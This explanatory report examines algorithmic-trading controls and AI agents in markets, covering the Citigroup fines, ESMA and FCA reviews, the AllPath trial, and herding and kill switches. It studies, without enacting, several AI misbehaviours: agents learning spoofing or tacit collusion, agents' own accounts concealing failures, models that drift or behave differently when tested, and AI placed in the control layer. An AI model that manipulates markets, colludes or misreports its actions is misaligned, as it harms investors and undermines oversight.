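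According to the PRA, Citigroup had corrected most of the problems its reviews identified by the end of May 2022. But the basket limit was still missing when the mistaken order was placed, 21 months after the auditors' report. After-the-fact review also has a response time, which lasts until someone changes the control.

The PRA considered the failings more serious because of the repeated warnings. It fined Citigroup £33.9m for weaknesses in the firm's controls between April 2018 and May 2022. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, described this as the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. The FCA fined the firm £27.8m. Both fines include a 30% discount for early settlement, and Citigroup did not dispute the FCA's findings. Together the fines exceeded Citigroup's trading loss, whereas Knight Capital's penalty was smaller than its loss.

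### What makes a block hard

ESMA announced the results of its 2024 review on 2 July 2025 (Regulation Tomorrow, *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II*, 2025). It gave firms and national regulators detailed guidance in its February 2026 briefing.

ESMA requires hard blocks. A block that a trader or trading desk can override does not count as hard, even if the firm calls it that. Traders may not get around a block by splitting the order into smaller ones. A colleague's agreement is not enough to lift a block. The firm must first thoroughly review the settings behind it, and risk and compliance staff must take part in any change to those settings.

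ESMA wants firms to set soft blocks below the hard limits, so that a warning comes first, and to show the warnings to monitoring staff as well as the trader. It also wants several soft blocks triggered at once to produce a separate alert. Under this arrangement, Citigroup's 646 soft warnings would have reached a second person before the order was sent.

ESMA also recommends that traders have to take an active step to dismiss a warning, such as re-entering the order's details. How well this works depends on which details they re-enter. A trader who believed that 58 million belonged in the units box might have typed it there again. Having to type the total value would have been a much better test, because the trader would have had to reconcile $58m with $196bn. Retyping also takes time, so firms can require it only for rare warnings.

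In its briefing, ESMA expects firms to set limits on a large order as a whole as well as on the small orders that an algorithm cuts from it. Citigroup's basket contained a separate large order for each of 349 shares, so a firm could follow that guidance for every share and still have no limit on the basket. The briefing also doesn't apply in the UK, where Citigroup's trader worked.

### Ten trading firms in 2025

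The UK's most recent evidence comes from the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which covered ten principal trading firms of different sizes. The FCA read each firm's latest self-assessment and supporting documents, then requested data and met the firms to discuss particular weaknesses.

All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran them on an internal server that every order had to pass through, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. Firms also introduced new algorithms slowly, starting with small trades that staff examined closely.

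The weaknesses were mostly in the human part of the system. Some firms had not recorded who was responsible for their pre-trade and post-trade controls. Some compliance staff did not understand well how the controls worked, and some knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the traders effectively. At certain firms, a few people handled a large volume of market-abuse alerts. Firms with no formal procedure for investigating these alerts often took longer to close them. Other firms had someone recheck a random selection of closed alerts, which was a useful practice.

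The FCA based its judgment of "adequate" largely on documents and discussions, and the published review does not describe any test of the controls with a deliberately wrong order. Citigroup's auditors had also rated many of its controls as effective. The ten firms were not banks, and the FCA does not say how it chose them, so the result can't show that a bank's order system would now stop a mistake like the one in 2022. The FCA told firms to keep reviewing their controls and obtained formal assurances about the required improvements, called attestations, from two of the ten, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

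The review also found a problem with algorithms that firms had bought from outside suppliers. Those firms relied on the supplier's simulations for testing, and some lacked a good technical understanding of how the supplier had developed the algorithms.

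## AI inside trading firms, 2024 to 2026

A firm that buys a fixed-rule algorithm can ask the supplier how it works, but even the people who built a learned model may be unable to explain why it produced a particular forecast or order. How much this matters for oversight depends on what firms let their models do, and most public information about that comes from the industry.

FMSB, the standards body for wholesale markets, sorted the uses of AI in its February 2026 review into three groups:

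- Support tools mostly read or write text. One might turn a client's chat message into a trade ticket. They typically have no direct contact with the market.
- Input modules supply an ordinary trading program with forecasts of prices or volumes, or with measures of liquidity. Practitioners mentioned these most often.
- System logic makes some of the trading decisions, such as which venue gets an order or how to split it up.

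The review's main reassurance is that these models work inside larger systems, people supervise them and can step in, and the limits on price, size and position are outside the AI. FMSB also argues that risk comes from the task's scope and complexity, not from the technique.

The review draws on discussions with FMSB members and doesn't count how many firms follow each practice. The members are well informed, but they would bear the cost of new rules, so they have an interest in FMSB's view that there is no clear need at present for separate rules for AI.

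In the first half of 2025, the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, surveyed investment firms, fund managers, trading firms and trading platforms. Of the 323 that answered, 53% used AI or planned to within a year (*AI in the Dutch asset management sector*, 2026). Among proprietary traders, which trade with their own money, the figure was 26 out of 36, or 72%. Most firms used AI mainly to gather and analyse information, but 65% of proprietary traders used it to tune the settings of trading algorithms and 62% used it to predict prices.

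These answers broadly fit the industry's account. But a model that tunes an algorithm's settings is closer to the trading decision than one that supplies a forecast, and AFM doesn't report whether a person approves the new settings.

Few of the 323 firms used agents, 78% had no plans to introduce them within 12 months, and 89% had no formal policy that covered them. The lack of a policy does no harm while a firm has no agents, but firms can easily adopt a technology before they write rules for it. At 73% of the firms, all employees could freely use public generative AI tools, but only 28% had a policy on such tools. The firms' answers are well over a year old.

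St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that traders still thought in November 2026 that agents were far from being able to do their job. The traders pointed to the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. They may be right, though the threat to their own jobs may bias their view.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee reached a similar view in April 2026. CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying* quotes the committee's finding that firms had not adopted generative or agentic AI "in a manner that would present systemic risk", though the committee thought the risks might grow rapidly. The commentary was written by a hydrologist in Canada who had never traded and had just used an AI coding tool to build a system that trades on prediction markets around the clock without supervision.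 One project doesn't represent the whole market, but neither the industry's review nor the Dutch survey would have detected it.

### Judging a model by its results

FMSB expects attempts to explain complex models to run into practical limits, so it wants firms to put more effort into checking what the models produce. Its approach has three parts:

1. Before using a model, the firm confirms that the same inputs give the same output, so that testers can repeat the results.
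2. While the model is in use, the firm compares its outputs with what actually happened.
3. Limits outside the model cap the damage from outputs that turn out to be wrong.

Suppose a model that forecasts the next hour's trading volume was off by 4% on average in testing. If its error climbs to 9%, staff can switch to a simpler forecast that afternoon without knowing which input caused the error. Finding the cause might take weeks and wouldn't change the decision.

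This works best when the firm can soon check whether each output was right. In another of the review's hypothetical cases, a tool searches a client's emails, calls and past trades, detects that the client has been trading less, and recommends a worse price tier. The firm can't check later market prices to see whether that was fair. A client who complains will want a reason, and FMSB acknowledges that the firm may not have a clear one.

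A good record is weak evidence about rare failures. If a model runs for 250 trading days, about a year, without a serious error, its failure rate could still be as high as one day in 84, or about three days a year, at the 95% confidence level. Limits outside the model therefore have to protect against failures that the record can't rule out.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch the errors of AI agents. Their position paper is about agents in general, not trading. Part of the disagreement arises because the two sides mean different things by "output". Staff can compare a forecast with a later number, whereas an agent produces a plan, a series of actions and its own account of them. The paper cites evidence that such accounts can conceal failures.

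ESMA gives explanation a larger role in its February 2026 briefing. Compliance staff must understand the firm's algorithms in general terms, and ESMA concludes from this that the algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. A firm could probably satisfy both bodies by explaining what a model is for, what data it uses and how its output changes an order, without accounting for every forecast. The briefing doesn't specify how much detail is enough.

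### Two learning market makers

One of the review's hypothetical cases involves much more autonomy. In it, two large dealers independently introduce market-making agents in the bonds of medium-sized companies. The agents use reinforcement learning, which means they try actions, receive a score and come to favour the actions that score well. They set their own bids, offers and order sizes with little human input, and they keep learning from live trading. In the AFM survey, 13 firms used reinforcement learning for some purpose.

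If the two agents are built alike and react to the same signal, they may withdraw together and leave bondholders with few buyers. Even a single agent can be dangerous, because it may mistake the effect of its own trades for news. Suppose buying $1m of a bond raises its price by 0.1%, and the agent has learned to buy another $0.8m for each 0.1% rise. Each purchase is smaller than the last, and the total levels off at $5m. If the agent has learned to buy $1.2m instead, its purchases keep growing until it reaches a limit.

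The third danger is that an agent learns spoofing on its own. FMSB thinks the potential harm is high but that the types of risk are familiar from other automated strategies. Besides independent controls, it wants two named owners for each agent, one for the code and one for how the business uses the agent.

This answer works better for runaway purchases, which a position limit will stop, than for misconduct. Azzutti (2024) points out in *AI Governance in Algorithmic Trading* that authorities in most jurisdictions have to prove intent or a similar state of mind to establish market manipulation. If an agent learns to spoof on its own, the regulator can question its named owner, but the owner may not have intended the spoofing.

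FMSB treats collusion between two AI agents as no different in principle from collusion between two traders. But traders who collude usually have to communicate, and investigators can look for the messages. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* cites work by Dou and co-authors in which learning agents kept profits above the competitive level without agreement or communication.

The review concedes that this much autonomy would raise difficult questions about how to test a system and whether its controls were reasonably designed.

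### When the reassurance would fail

FMSB said its reassurance would no longer hold if AI were fully autonomous, with nobody supervising it or able to intervene, or if AI were used inside the control layer. It had seen neither in wholesale markets, and it did not expect firms to hand supervision to AI in the near term.

AI in the control layer is easier to overlook, because a firm could use it and still keep a person in charge. Suppose a trading model proposes one bad order in 1,000 and a separate check misses one bad order in 100, so that one order in 100,000 is a bad one that gets through. If the firm replaces the check with a second model trained on the same data, the two models will tend to make mistakes on the same orders. If the second model misses half of the bad orders, one order in 2,000 will be a bad one that gets through, 50 times as many as before. The supervisor's screen would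 still show that every order had passed a check.

Retail trading is already close to both conditions. Most of the systems that Wang and Saxena scored could trade with no mandatory human step, and more than half of those that could place orders enforced no pre-trade limit outside the model. Professional firms may use AI in the slower controls first. The two surveillance managers quoted earlier expected agents to take over the first sorting of market-abuse alerts. This is less dangerous than letting AI approve orders, but if an agent wrongly closes an alert, a person may never see it.

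### Models that change between tests

A fixed-rule algorithm changes only when someone releases a new version, so the firm can test each version before using it. But a model that learns from live data can change without a release. This applies to models that aren't agents too. The currency dealer in the FMSB review, for example, uses its models mostly to supply inputs and still refines them on live market data.

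*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* argues that pre-trade limits restrict what a system may do but don't show staff whether it still makes decisions in the way the firm validated. In the paper's example, a hedge fund's trading signal depends on another company's language model. The fund's returns change after the supplier upgrades the model, but no alert appears because no single component is broken.

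ESMA warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm retests its model whenever an update raises the average order size by more than 5%, and weekly retraining raises it by 2% each time. No update triggers a test, but after a year the average order is 2.8 times its original size. If the firm compared each version with the last one it had tested, instead of the previous week's, it would run a new test in the third week.

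The briefing lists retraining among the changes after which it would be good practice to consider a new test. Firms must also timestamp, approve and record every material change. If retraining counts as a material change, a model retrained nightly would need about 250 approvals a year. Nobody could study them all closely, so software would have to run the tests and pass only unusual results to a person. The list also includes replacing an outside supplier or data feed, but a fund can act on a supplier's upgrade only if it knows the upgrade has happened.

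One proposed drift alarm measures how strongly a strategy's decisions respond to costs. In a simplified example, trading costs 1 cent a share half the time and 3 cents the other half. When the firm validates the model, it buys 150 shares at the low cost and 50 at the high one. The covariance is the average product of each cost's distance from the average cost and each purchase's distance from the average purchase:

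at validation: ½ × (−1 × 50) + ½ × (1 × −50) = −50

six months later: ½ × (−1 × 10) + ½ × (1 × −10) = −10

By then the model is buying 110 shares when the cost is low and 90 when it is high. It still buys 100 on average, so the change doesn't affect any size limit, but the model has almost stopped avoiding expensive trades. A firm could calculate the alarm in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, but the evidence for it comes from synthetic data, so nobody yet knows how well it would work on a live desk.

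Only 10% of the firms that the AFM surveyed called model drift a challenge. The regulator took this as a sign that most were at an early stage of using AI. Some may also not have been measuring drift.

Drift also affects limits set in advance. A firm may have set a $10m position limit for a model that rarely went above $3m. If the retrained model uses the full $10m every day, the firm's usual exposure has more than tripled without any orders being blocked. The firm would see this change in a record of how close the model comes to its limits, but not in a record of rejected orders.

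### Surprising trades and unread approvals

A person watching trades live has to recognize a fault before stopping it. At Knight Capital, software could have compared the shares sold with the shares customers had asked to sell. When a model chooses its own trades, there are no customer orders to compare them with. An unexpected trade may also be one of the model's best, since a firm gains little from a model that only does what its traders would have done anyway. FMSB acknowledges that less transparent models could slow the detection and containment of problems.

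Suppose a model makes 200 surprising but sound trades a year and two faulty ones, and a supervisor can't tell them apart on the screen. A surprising trade then has about a 1% chance of being faulty. If a needless stop costs $2m, as in the earlier calculation for Knight, stopping at once is worthwhile only if a fault would cost more than about $200m in the minute it takes to check. A sensible supervisor will therefore almost always let the model continue, even when the trade is faulty. Firms have to rely more on automatic limits on positions and losses, because these don't depend on telling sound trades from faulty ones.

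The firm could instead make an agent ask for approval before it acts. But people who receive one request after another stop checking them closely, a problem Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. To judge a request, a person has to keep track of the agent's goal, its plan, its earlier actions and the data behind them. Agents produce this material faster than anyone can read it.

People who approve an agent's work for a long time may also get worse at doing that work themselves. In 1983 Bainbridge described it as an "irony of automation" that operators get less practice as a system does more, which leaves them less prepared when it fails. A trader who has spent three years approving an agent's bond prices may struggle to set them alone in a crisis. This loss of skill would add to the automation bias seen at Citigroup. The recent evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes largely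 from other work, such as programming and essay writing, so the size of the effect in trading is unknown.

### A trading agent with and without approval

*AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) is a rare account of one agent that ran first with human approval and then partly without it. The agent, also called AllPath, is a personal trading agent that uses Anthropic's Claude models. It traded US shares and options at live market prices, but with pretend money.

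During the day, ordinary code checks prices every 15 to 60 minutes and applies the trading rules. After the market closes, a language model reviews the day and can propose changes to those rules, but it can't place orders during this review. The code blocks any revision that would give the agent more authority or switch a strategy on or off.

From 11 to 27 August 2026, Zhang, who was also the operator, had to approve every revision from the nightly review. From the evening of 27 August until 2 October, these revisions took effect automatically if they passed the code's checks. Revisions from the operator's chats with the agent still needed approval.

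| Source of the revision | Period | Who or what checked it | Proposals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly review | 11–27 August | Code, then the operator | 6 | 4 approved, 2 rejected |
| Nightly review | 27 August–2 October | Code only | 56 | All applied within about two minutes |
| Chat | 28 August–2 October | Code, then the operator | 57 | 53 approved, 1 rejected, 3 replaced by newer drafts |

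All three rejections among the 119 proposals came from a person, not from the code's checks. In two cases, shares in chip companies had risen above the agent's planned purchase prices, and the agent proposed buying closer to the current price. Zhang refused, believing that chip shares move in cycles and that the price would fall again. The outcome is unknown, but a position limit could not have resolved that disagreement.

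The agent also found an error in one strategy's position cap that a person had missed. The cap was set to 12, intended to mean 12%, but the system measured positions as fractions of the account, so the cap allowed 1,200% and restricted nothing. The agent proposed a correction, and Zhang approved it.

The operator's first six decisions took a median of 8.8 hours, so an approved nightly proposal usually took effect the next morning. At that pace, the answer to a 9 p.m. proposal would arrive before 6 a.m., well before the market opened, and no trading time would be lost. The longest wait, 80.7 hours over a weekend, must have missed at least one full trading day. Approval at this pace suits changes of strategy but is too slow to stop a program that is trading out of control.

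In the second period the agent made 113 proposals in about 36 days, or roughly three a day, which was a light workload for one person. A firm with 200 such agents would receive about 630 a day. At five minutes each, reading them would take 52 hours a day, or full-time work for six or seven people. Many of the revisions in the chat channel probably began with the operator's own requests, so the high approval rate there doesn't show that the operator was approving proposals without thinking.

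Once the nightly revisions took effect automatically, human review came afterwards. The agent added 19 rules on its own, and Zhang eventually removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days. The removed rules weren't necessarily bad, but a bad rule could now operate for about a week, whereas the earlier arrangement allowed it to be stopped before it took effect. The changes to stops, the price levels for selling, showed no steady drift towards more risk. Four moved a stop closer to the market price and five moved one further away.

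Some of the worst faults passed every automatic check. All four live strategies once had the status "draft" for days, so the code wasn't monitoring them and their stop-loss rules were inactive, while every screen looked normal. Later, the broker's replies looked successful, so the system recorded orders as submitted when none existed. Zhang found both problems by hand. The interface now puts a "not monitored" label on any strategy the code skips.

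The automatic period had one more safeguard, a drawdown breaker that would again require human approval for nightly revisions if the account fell by a set fraction from its peak. Trading would continue in the meantime. The breaker never tripped, so nobody knows whether it would have reacted in time.

This was a single deployment lasting seven and a half weeks, and its operator wrote the paper about it. The two periods were consecutive and had different market conditions, so comparing them can't show which arrangement was safer, and Zhang doesn't claim it can. Because only 12 orders went through human approval, the comparison is about changes to the rules rather than individual trades. Someone with real savings at stake might also check more carefully, or interfere more out of anxiety.

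### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, people must be able to interpret the system's outputs, watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, and intervene or override. But ESMA confirmed in February 2026 that algorithmic trading is not currently a high-risk use, so that use alone doesn't bring a trading model under Article 14. The list of high-risk uses is subject to annual review. Lighter disclosure duties may apply if a trading system deals directly with the public.

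European trading firms still have to follow RTS 6, which doesn't specifically address AI but applies to an algorithm whether or not it has learned its behaviour. ESMA also wants national regulators to check how firms take AI into account in their annual self-assessments.

Azzutti considers the trading rules insufficient. They treat all algorithms alike, however complex, and rely heavily on firms to assess themselves, while regulators do little auditing of the algorithms. He would borrow the AI Act's approach and set stricter requirements for riskier trading models. But the AI Act accepts some remaining risk, so it doesn't fit perfectly with EU market abuse law, which allows no manipulation.

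US bank regulators have excluded generative and agentic AI from their main guidance on models. On 17 April 2026 three agencies replaced the guidance that banks had used since 2011 to test and monitor their models. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, states that these kinds of AI are "not within the scope of this guidance" because they are new and changing rapidly. The guidance does cover other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026), so it should apply to a conventional price-forecasting model.

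Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists SR 11-7 among the documents that the agencies withdrew. Two months earlier, FMSB had cited SR 11-7 as one of the frameworks that already manage the risks of AI in trading. The new guidance still covers the forecasting models that FMSB's members mentioned most often, but it does not cover language models that turn news into trading signals, or AI agents.

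Despite the exclusion, a bank that uses an agent to trade shares must apply the automatic limits in the US market access rule. But the exclusion leaves a gap in validation, where a bank would test an agent's design and check it for drift. According to KPMG, the agencies plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

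## Many AI agents at once and the idea of a market-wide kill switch

Even if a bank validates its own AI agent, limits its positions and watches it all day, the market can still break down. The bank's controls restrict only its own trades. Its staff can't see how many other firms' agents are about to make the same trade, a pattern economists call herding.

The danger depends on how alike the agents are. Suppose 50 firms each run an agent with a position limit of $100m. When news arrives, each agent either buys or sells $100m, and each choice is equally likely. The typical gap between total buying and total selling (its standard deviation) is:

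typical gap = $100m × √(50 + 50 × 49 × *r*)

Here *r* is the correlation between any two agents' decisions. If the agents decide independently, *r* is 0 and the gap is about $0.7bn, because most purchases and sales cancel out. If they always agree, *r* is 1 and the gap is $5bn. Even with a weak tendency to agree (*r* = 0.2), the gap is $2.3bn, more than three times as large as with independent agents. No agent exceeds its limit in any of these cases, and a supervisor at any one firm would see a single ordinary trade.

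Firms' agents may be similar because they rely on the same suppliers. According to the June 2026 minutes of the Bank of England's AI Consortium, one group of members found few alternative suppliers of AI models and computing power. The group based this partly on a survey of its own professional contacts, so the evidence is thin. Another group studied how problems could spread. An outage at a shared supplier might affect many firms within minutes, while similar errors might build up slowly and be noticed only when someone compares several firms.

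A firm's end-of-day review would probably miss a slow failure shared by many firms. If 20 firms use the same language model to read company accounts, and it misreads one term, each firm finds a small loss with no obvious cause. Someone would have to compare the 20 firms' records to see the common error.

Shared suppliers could also make firms withdraw together, as many market makers did in the 2010 flash crash and the 2016 fall in the pound. Suppose ten dealers each bid for $20m of bonds, and their clients want to sell $100m. If six of the dealers use the same model and it goes offline, each follows its own safety procedure and withdraws its bid, leaving bids for only $80m.

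### Days into minutes

Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada argue that AI could make financial crises much faster. Their argument starts from the way banks and funds behave under severe stress:

1. Most of the time, a financial institution tries to make a profit. In a crisis, it mainly tries to survive.
2. It must then choose between staying in the market and running, which means selling assets and withdrawing the money it has lent.
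3. Staying pays if the others stay, since assets are cheap. If the others run, the last to leave loses most.
4. Each institution therefore has to guess what the others will do. Human managers may take days over this, with phone calls and committee meetings.
5. AI systems could process the same information and reach a decision almost at once. If they expect the others to run, they do best by running first.

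A crisis that used to take days or weeks could then take minutes or hours. This could happen even if no model is faulty, because each system makes the best choice for its owner. Danielsson and Uthemann also accept that AI may calm markets most of the time, because systems that classify a shock as harmless will stay in the market and buy. They expect smaller ordinary fluctuations but more extreme crises.

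Governments have often arranged rescues over a weekend, while markets were closed. They could not convene a meeting during a 20-minute run, so Danielsson and Uthemann want central banks to have their own AI systems and emergency lending that starts automatically.

The counterargument is that models may differ, or may have enough information to avoid panic selling. A fund that holds shares for years may buy what a fast trading firm wants to sell. A model with good information might identify a forced sale as a chance to buy at a low price. Firms also have a commercial reason to trade differently, because a trade becomes less profitable as more of them make it.

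This objection is reasonable in normal conditions, but different models can still share the same constraints. Two funds may choose their shares in completely different ways but both have to sell after a 5% loss, and at that point the variety in their models no longer helps. Better information also has a limit, which an episode in April 2025 illustrates.

On 7 April 2025, share prices were falling because of new US tariffs when a headline spread on social media, and then through news organizations, that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause. The S&P 500, which had been down more than 4%, rose to more than 3% above its previous close. The White House called the report false, and most of the gain disappeared within minutes. Two days later Trump did announce a 90-day pause for most countries, and the index rose 9.5%. The buyers on 7 April had correctly predicted how such news would affect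 prices, but they had acted on a false report.

The price movements don't show how much of the buying came from people, ordinary algorithms or AI. But they show how expensive it can be to check a headline first. Suppose a true headline will raise prices by 3%, and a false one will cost an early buyer 3%. A buyer who spends two minutes checking avoids the false ones but earns only 0.5% on the true ones. If *p* is the probability that the headline is true, buying immediately is better when:

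*p* × 3% − (1 − *p*) × 3% > *p* × 0.5%

This holds whenever *p* is above about 55%. A better model would estimate *p* more accurately, and it might have noticed that nobody could find the source of the quotation. But every model that estimates *p* at 60% will still buy without waiting. The US market-wide circuit breaker would not have stopped them, because it has no trigger for a rise.

### What Breeden said in Sintra

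Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, discussed herding by AI agents in *Agents of change*, a speech to the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Portugal, on 30 June 2026. Citing FMSB's review, she said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. She added that this could change quickly. Agents that respond in similar ways to the same triggers could make markets more volatile under stress, especially if their objectives have drifted from the original ones. She argued that regulators therefore have to ask whether the financial system can observe and contain the models' behaviour, as well as whether each firm uses the models well.

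The Bank was already working with two partners on simulations of herding. Breeden said this work "can also explore" whether markets that use AI agents are resilient enough, whether the agents' objectives could include public policy aims, and "whether guardrails are needed, analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches". The guardrails would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She did not propose a rule, a design or a date for them.

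Her remark about human oversight came later in the speech and covered shopping and payments as well as trading. She said existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic". Because she was referring to all actions, her statement is compatible with human approval of a few large trades, and it is not a criticism of stop buttons or limits set in advance. Members of the AI Consortium, which she co-chairs, made a similar point in June, observing that many firms rely on a human in the loop but that this may not be practical in every context.

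Some coverage went further than the speech. AGCC, a Scottish chamber of commerce, relayed a Times report and said Breeden had "called for" a kill switch. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* was more accurate, since the Bank was at least studying the question. A newsletter, *Agents of Change, Indeed*, attributed to her the claim that 52% of finance firms were already experimenting with agentic AI, and compared the agents to thousands of unsupervised junior traders.

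The speech contains no such figure. Even if the figure is accurate, it does not show that half of finance firms run autonomous traders, because a firm that experiments with an agent may be using it to summarize research or answer customers. The 2025 Dutch survey found that few of its 323 firms used agents for any purpose.

Changing the agents' objectives is the least familiar of Breeden's three possible remedies. Suppose an agent that keeps buying during a panic loses $1m for its owner but saves other investors $3m. The market as a whole is better off, but because the owner bears the loss, no firm is likely to voluntarily adopt an objective that rewards such buying. A regulator would have to require it of every firm and find a way to check compliance.

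The Bank's interest in the subject predates the speech. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an outside member of its Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time but that herding could become one (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In April 2026, after MPs had accused it of a "wait-and-see" approach, the Bank replied that it was testing for herding that could make sell-offs worse (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*). By November Hall was warning that trading agents might collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). None of these warnings describes an event that agents caused.

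### Simulated investors

The simulations that Breeden mentioned are part of *Project Logos* (2026), which the BIS, the Bank of England and Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, launched on 4 June 2026. The project creates an artificial market with two kinds of portfolio managers, those that follow fixed rules and those based on large language models. The researchers will compare how the two kinds interpret information, divide money between investments and respond to constraints, to find out what makes the agents' decisions more or less alike.

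According to a BIS summary, the project also aims to study how agents amplify stress and to explore interventions that might change their behaviour. It is due to produce a working prototype and a report, but was still under way at the end of August 2026. Its agents manage portfolios, so its results will be more relevant to funds that move into the same shares over days or weeks than to market makers that withdraw within seconds.

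*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, an ECB research bulletin published on 21 May 2026, summarizes experiments from the working paper *Ex Machina*. The paper is by Anand, Leonello and colleagues, who do not speak for the ECB. In the experiments, several AI agents invest in the same mutual fund, and each must decide independently whether to redeem its shares (take its money out) or stay invested.

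An investor's best choice depends on the state of the economy and on what the other investors do. If conditions are bad enough, the fund fails whatever investors decide. If conditions are good enough, it survives even if everyone redeems, so nobody has a reason to leave. In between, as in a bank run, each investor does best by doing what the others do, whether that is staying or redeeming.

The researchers tested two kinds of AI. The first was Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which an agent keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. All the Q-learning investors redeemed together, even when the economy was strong and they would have done better to stay invested.

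The bulletin blames the "hot stove effect", named after a remark of Mark Twain's that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. Suppose redeeming always pays 1. Staying pays 2 nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time, when the fund defaults, so it is worth 1.8 on average. After each result, the agent moves its estimate halfway towards what it has just received:

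new estimate = old estimate + ½ × (payoff − old estimate)

If the agent's estimate for staying is 1.8 and the fund then defaults, the estimate falls to 0.9. That is below the value of redeeming, which is 1, so the agent redeems. From then on it gets no evidence about staying unless its program makes it experiment occasionally, so a single bad result may leave its estimate permanently wrong. These numbers are invented, but the ECB experiment produced the same pattern.

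The second kind of AI, language models, behaved very differently. They never redeemed when the economy was strong. When it was in the middle range, they disagreed, even though they were identical models with identical instructions. The researchers used another language model to read each agent's written reasoning and infer what it expected the others to do. The agents had formed different expectations because economic theory allows either outcome and the instructions favoured neither.

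This is evidence against the simplest argument about herding, that firms with the same model will make the same trade. But when the researchers then gave each language model its own slightly inaccurate information about the economy, the agents' expectations became more similar, and they began to take the same action. The Q-learning investors didn't respond to this information.

The ECB bulletin presents private information as a possible remedy because it makes the language models more predictable. In a real market, this would help if the models all stayed in the fund, but if they all redeemed, the fund might fail. The result also counts against the argument that better-informed models will be more varied, since extra information made these models behave more alike. The bulletin suggests that circuit breakers might help limit excessive withdrawals, though its experiments didn't test one.

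The fund game leaves out most of what determines how a market crash develops, including an order book, market makers and a risk manager with a stop button. Its results therefore don't show whether a panic among agents would last minutes or days, or whether existing limits would contain it. The Q-learning result may also depend on how often the agents experiment and how strongly they react to a loss. The language models relied on economic theory in their reasoning, so they may partly have been repeating what textbooks say about bank runs.

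Simulated agents may also behave differently from the same models at work, and Breeden mentioned evidence that some AI models do. A more basic difference is that real firms will combine a shared model with their own data, instructions and limits. Running copies of one model in a laboratory therefore cannot measure *r*, the correlation between different firms' agents and the most important number in the earlier formula. To measure it, regulators would need records of what the agents at many firms did.

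Members of the AI Consortium preferred wargaming to forecasting. In a wargame, people act out a crisis to discover how it might go wrong. The Bank of England has already run exercises with several rounds, in which financial firms learn what the others have done and respond. These exercises include the managers whom the simulations leave out, but they are far too slow to reproduce decisions that agents make in seconds. The two methods would work best together, with a simulation supplying the first few minutes of a crisis and people working out what they would do next.

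### Crypto markets on 10 October 2025

Crypto markets, where people trade digital currencies such as bitcoin, have no closing time or common halt. On Friday 10 October 2025, after the US stock market had closed, President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Investors in US shares had the weekend to think about the news, but crypto traders had to react at once, when it was before dawn on Saturday in much of Asia.

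Many of them had borrowed heavily. A trader might put up $10,000 to hold $100,000 of bitcoin futures. A 10% fall would wipe out the $10,000, so the exchange's software sells the position slightly before that point, which is called a liquidation. The sale pushes the price down towards the level at which the software will liquidate the next trader, much as stop orders did in 2010.

Bitcoin fell by more than 10% at its worst, and many smaller currencies fell much further. Widely quoted counts put the liquidations at about $19bn in 24 hours, across more than 1.6 million accounts. The counts depend on what the exchanges choose to publish, so the true total is uncertain. The liquidation software followed fixed rules, and the episode could have happened as it did without any AI agents.

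Each exchange could stop its own trading, but no one could stop trading on all of them. On Binance, the largest, a token meant to be worth a dollar traded at about 65 cents, while its price elsewhere stayed much closer to a dollar. Binance's software valued customers' collateral at Binance's own low price and so liquidated some customers' positions. Binance later paid compensation. A similar problem occurred during the 2016 fall in the pound, when some programs relied on a futures price that had stopped matching the rest of the market.

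Several exchanges also used a last resort called auto-deleveraging. When an exchange can't sell the losing positions for enough money to cover the losses, it closes some of the winning positions on the other side. This protects the exchange but can remove a trader's hedge. Suppose a firm owned $10m of a digital currency and had bet against the same amount in futures, so that gains on one would cover losses on the other. If an exchange closed the futures position and the currency then fell another 10%, the firm would lose $1m that the hedge would have covered.

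A common halt might have slowed the liquidations and given traders time to add money to their accounts or find out which prices were right. But it would also have stopped them from selling, and it would not have removed the debt that made the liquidations so large. A trader who had borrowed ten times as much as she could afford would still have been in trouble when trading resumed.

### What would trigger an AI kill switch

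A kill switch for AI agents would have to cover many firms and several kinds of market. Its designers would first need to decide what should set it off. Breeden spoke of "faulty AI models", but Danielsson and Uthemann argue that the market can fail even when the models work properly, and a trigger that detects only faulty models would miss that kind of failure.

| Possible trigger | What it would catch | Main weakness |
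|---|---|---|
| A large fall in a share index | A broad crash, whatever the cause | Misses trouble in one product and sudden rises |
| A sudden price move in one product | A flash crash or an upward jump | Can't tell AI trades from a reaction to real news |
| Too many AI orders on the same side | Herding, perhaps before prices move far | Also stops agents that are right to agree |
| A report of a fault from a firm or AI supplier | A known error in a shared model | Someone must find the fault and report it quickly |

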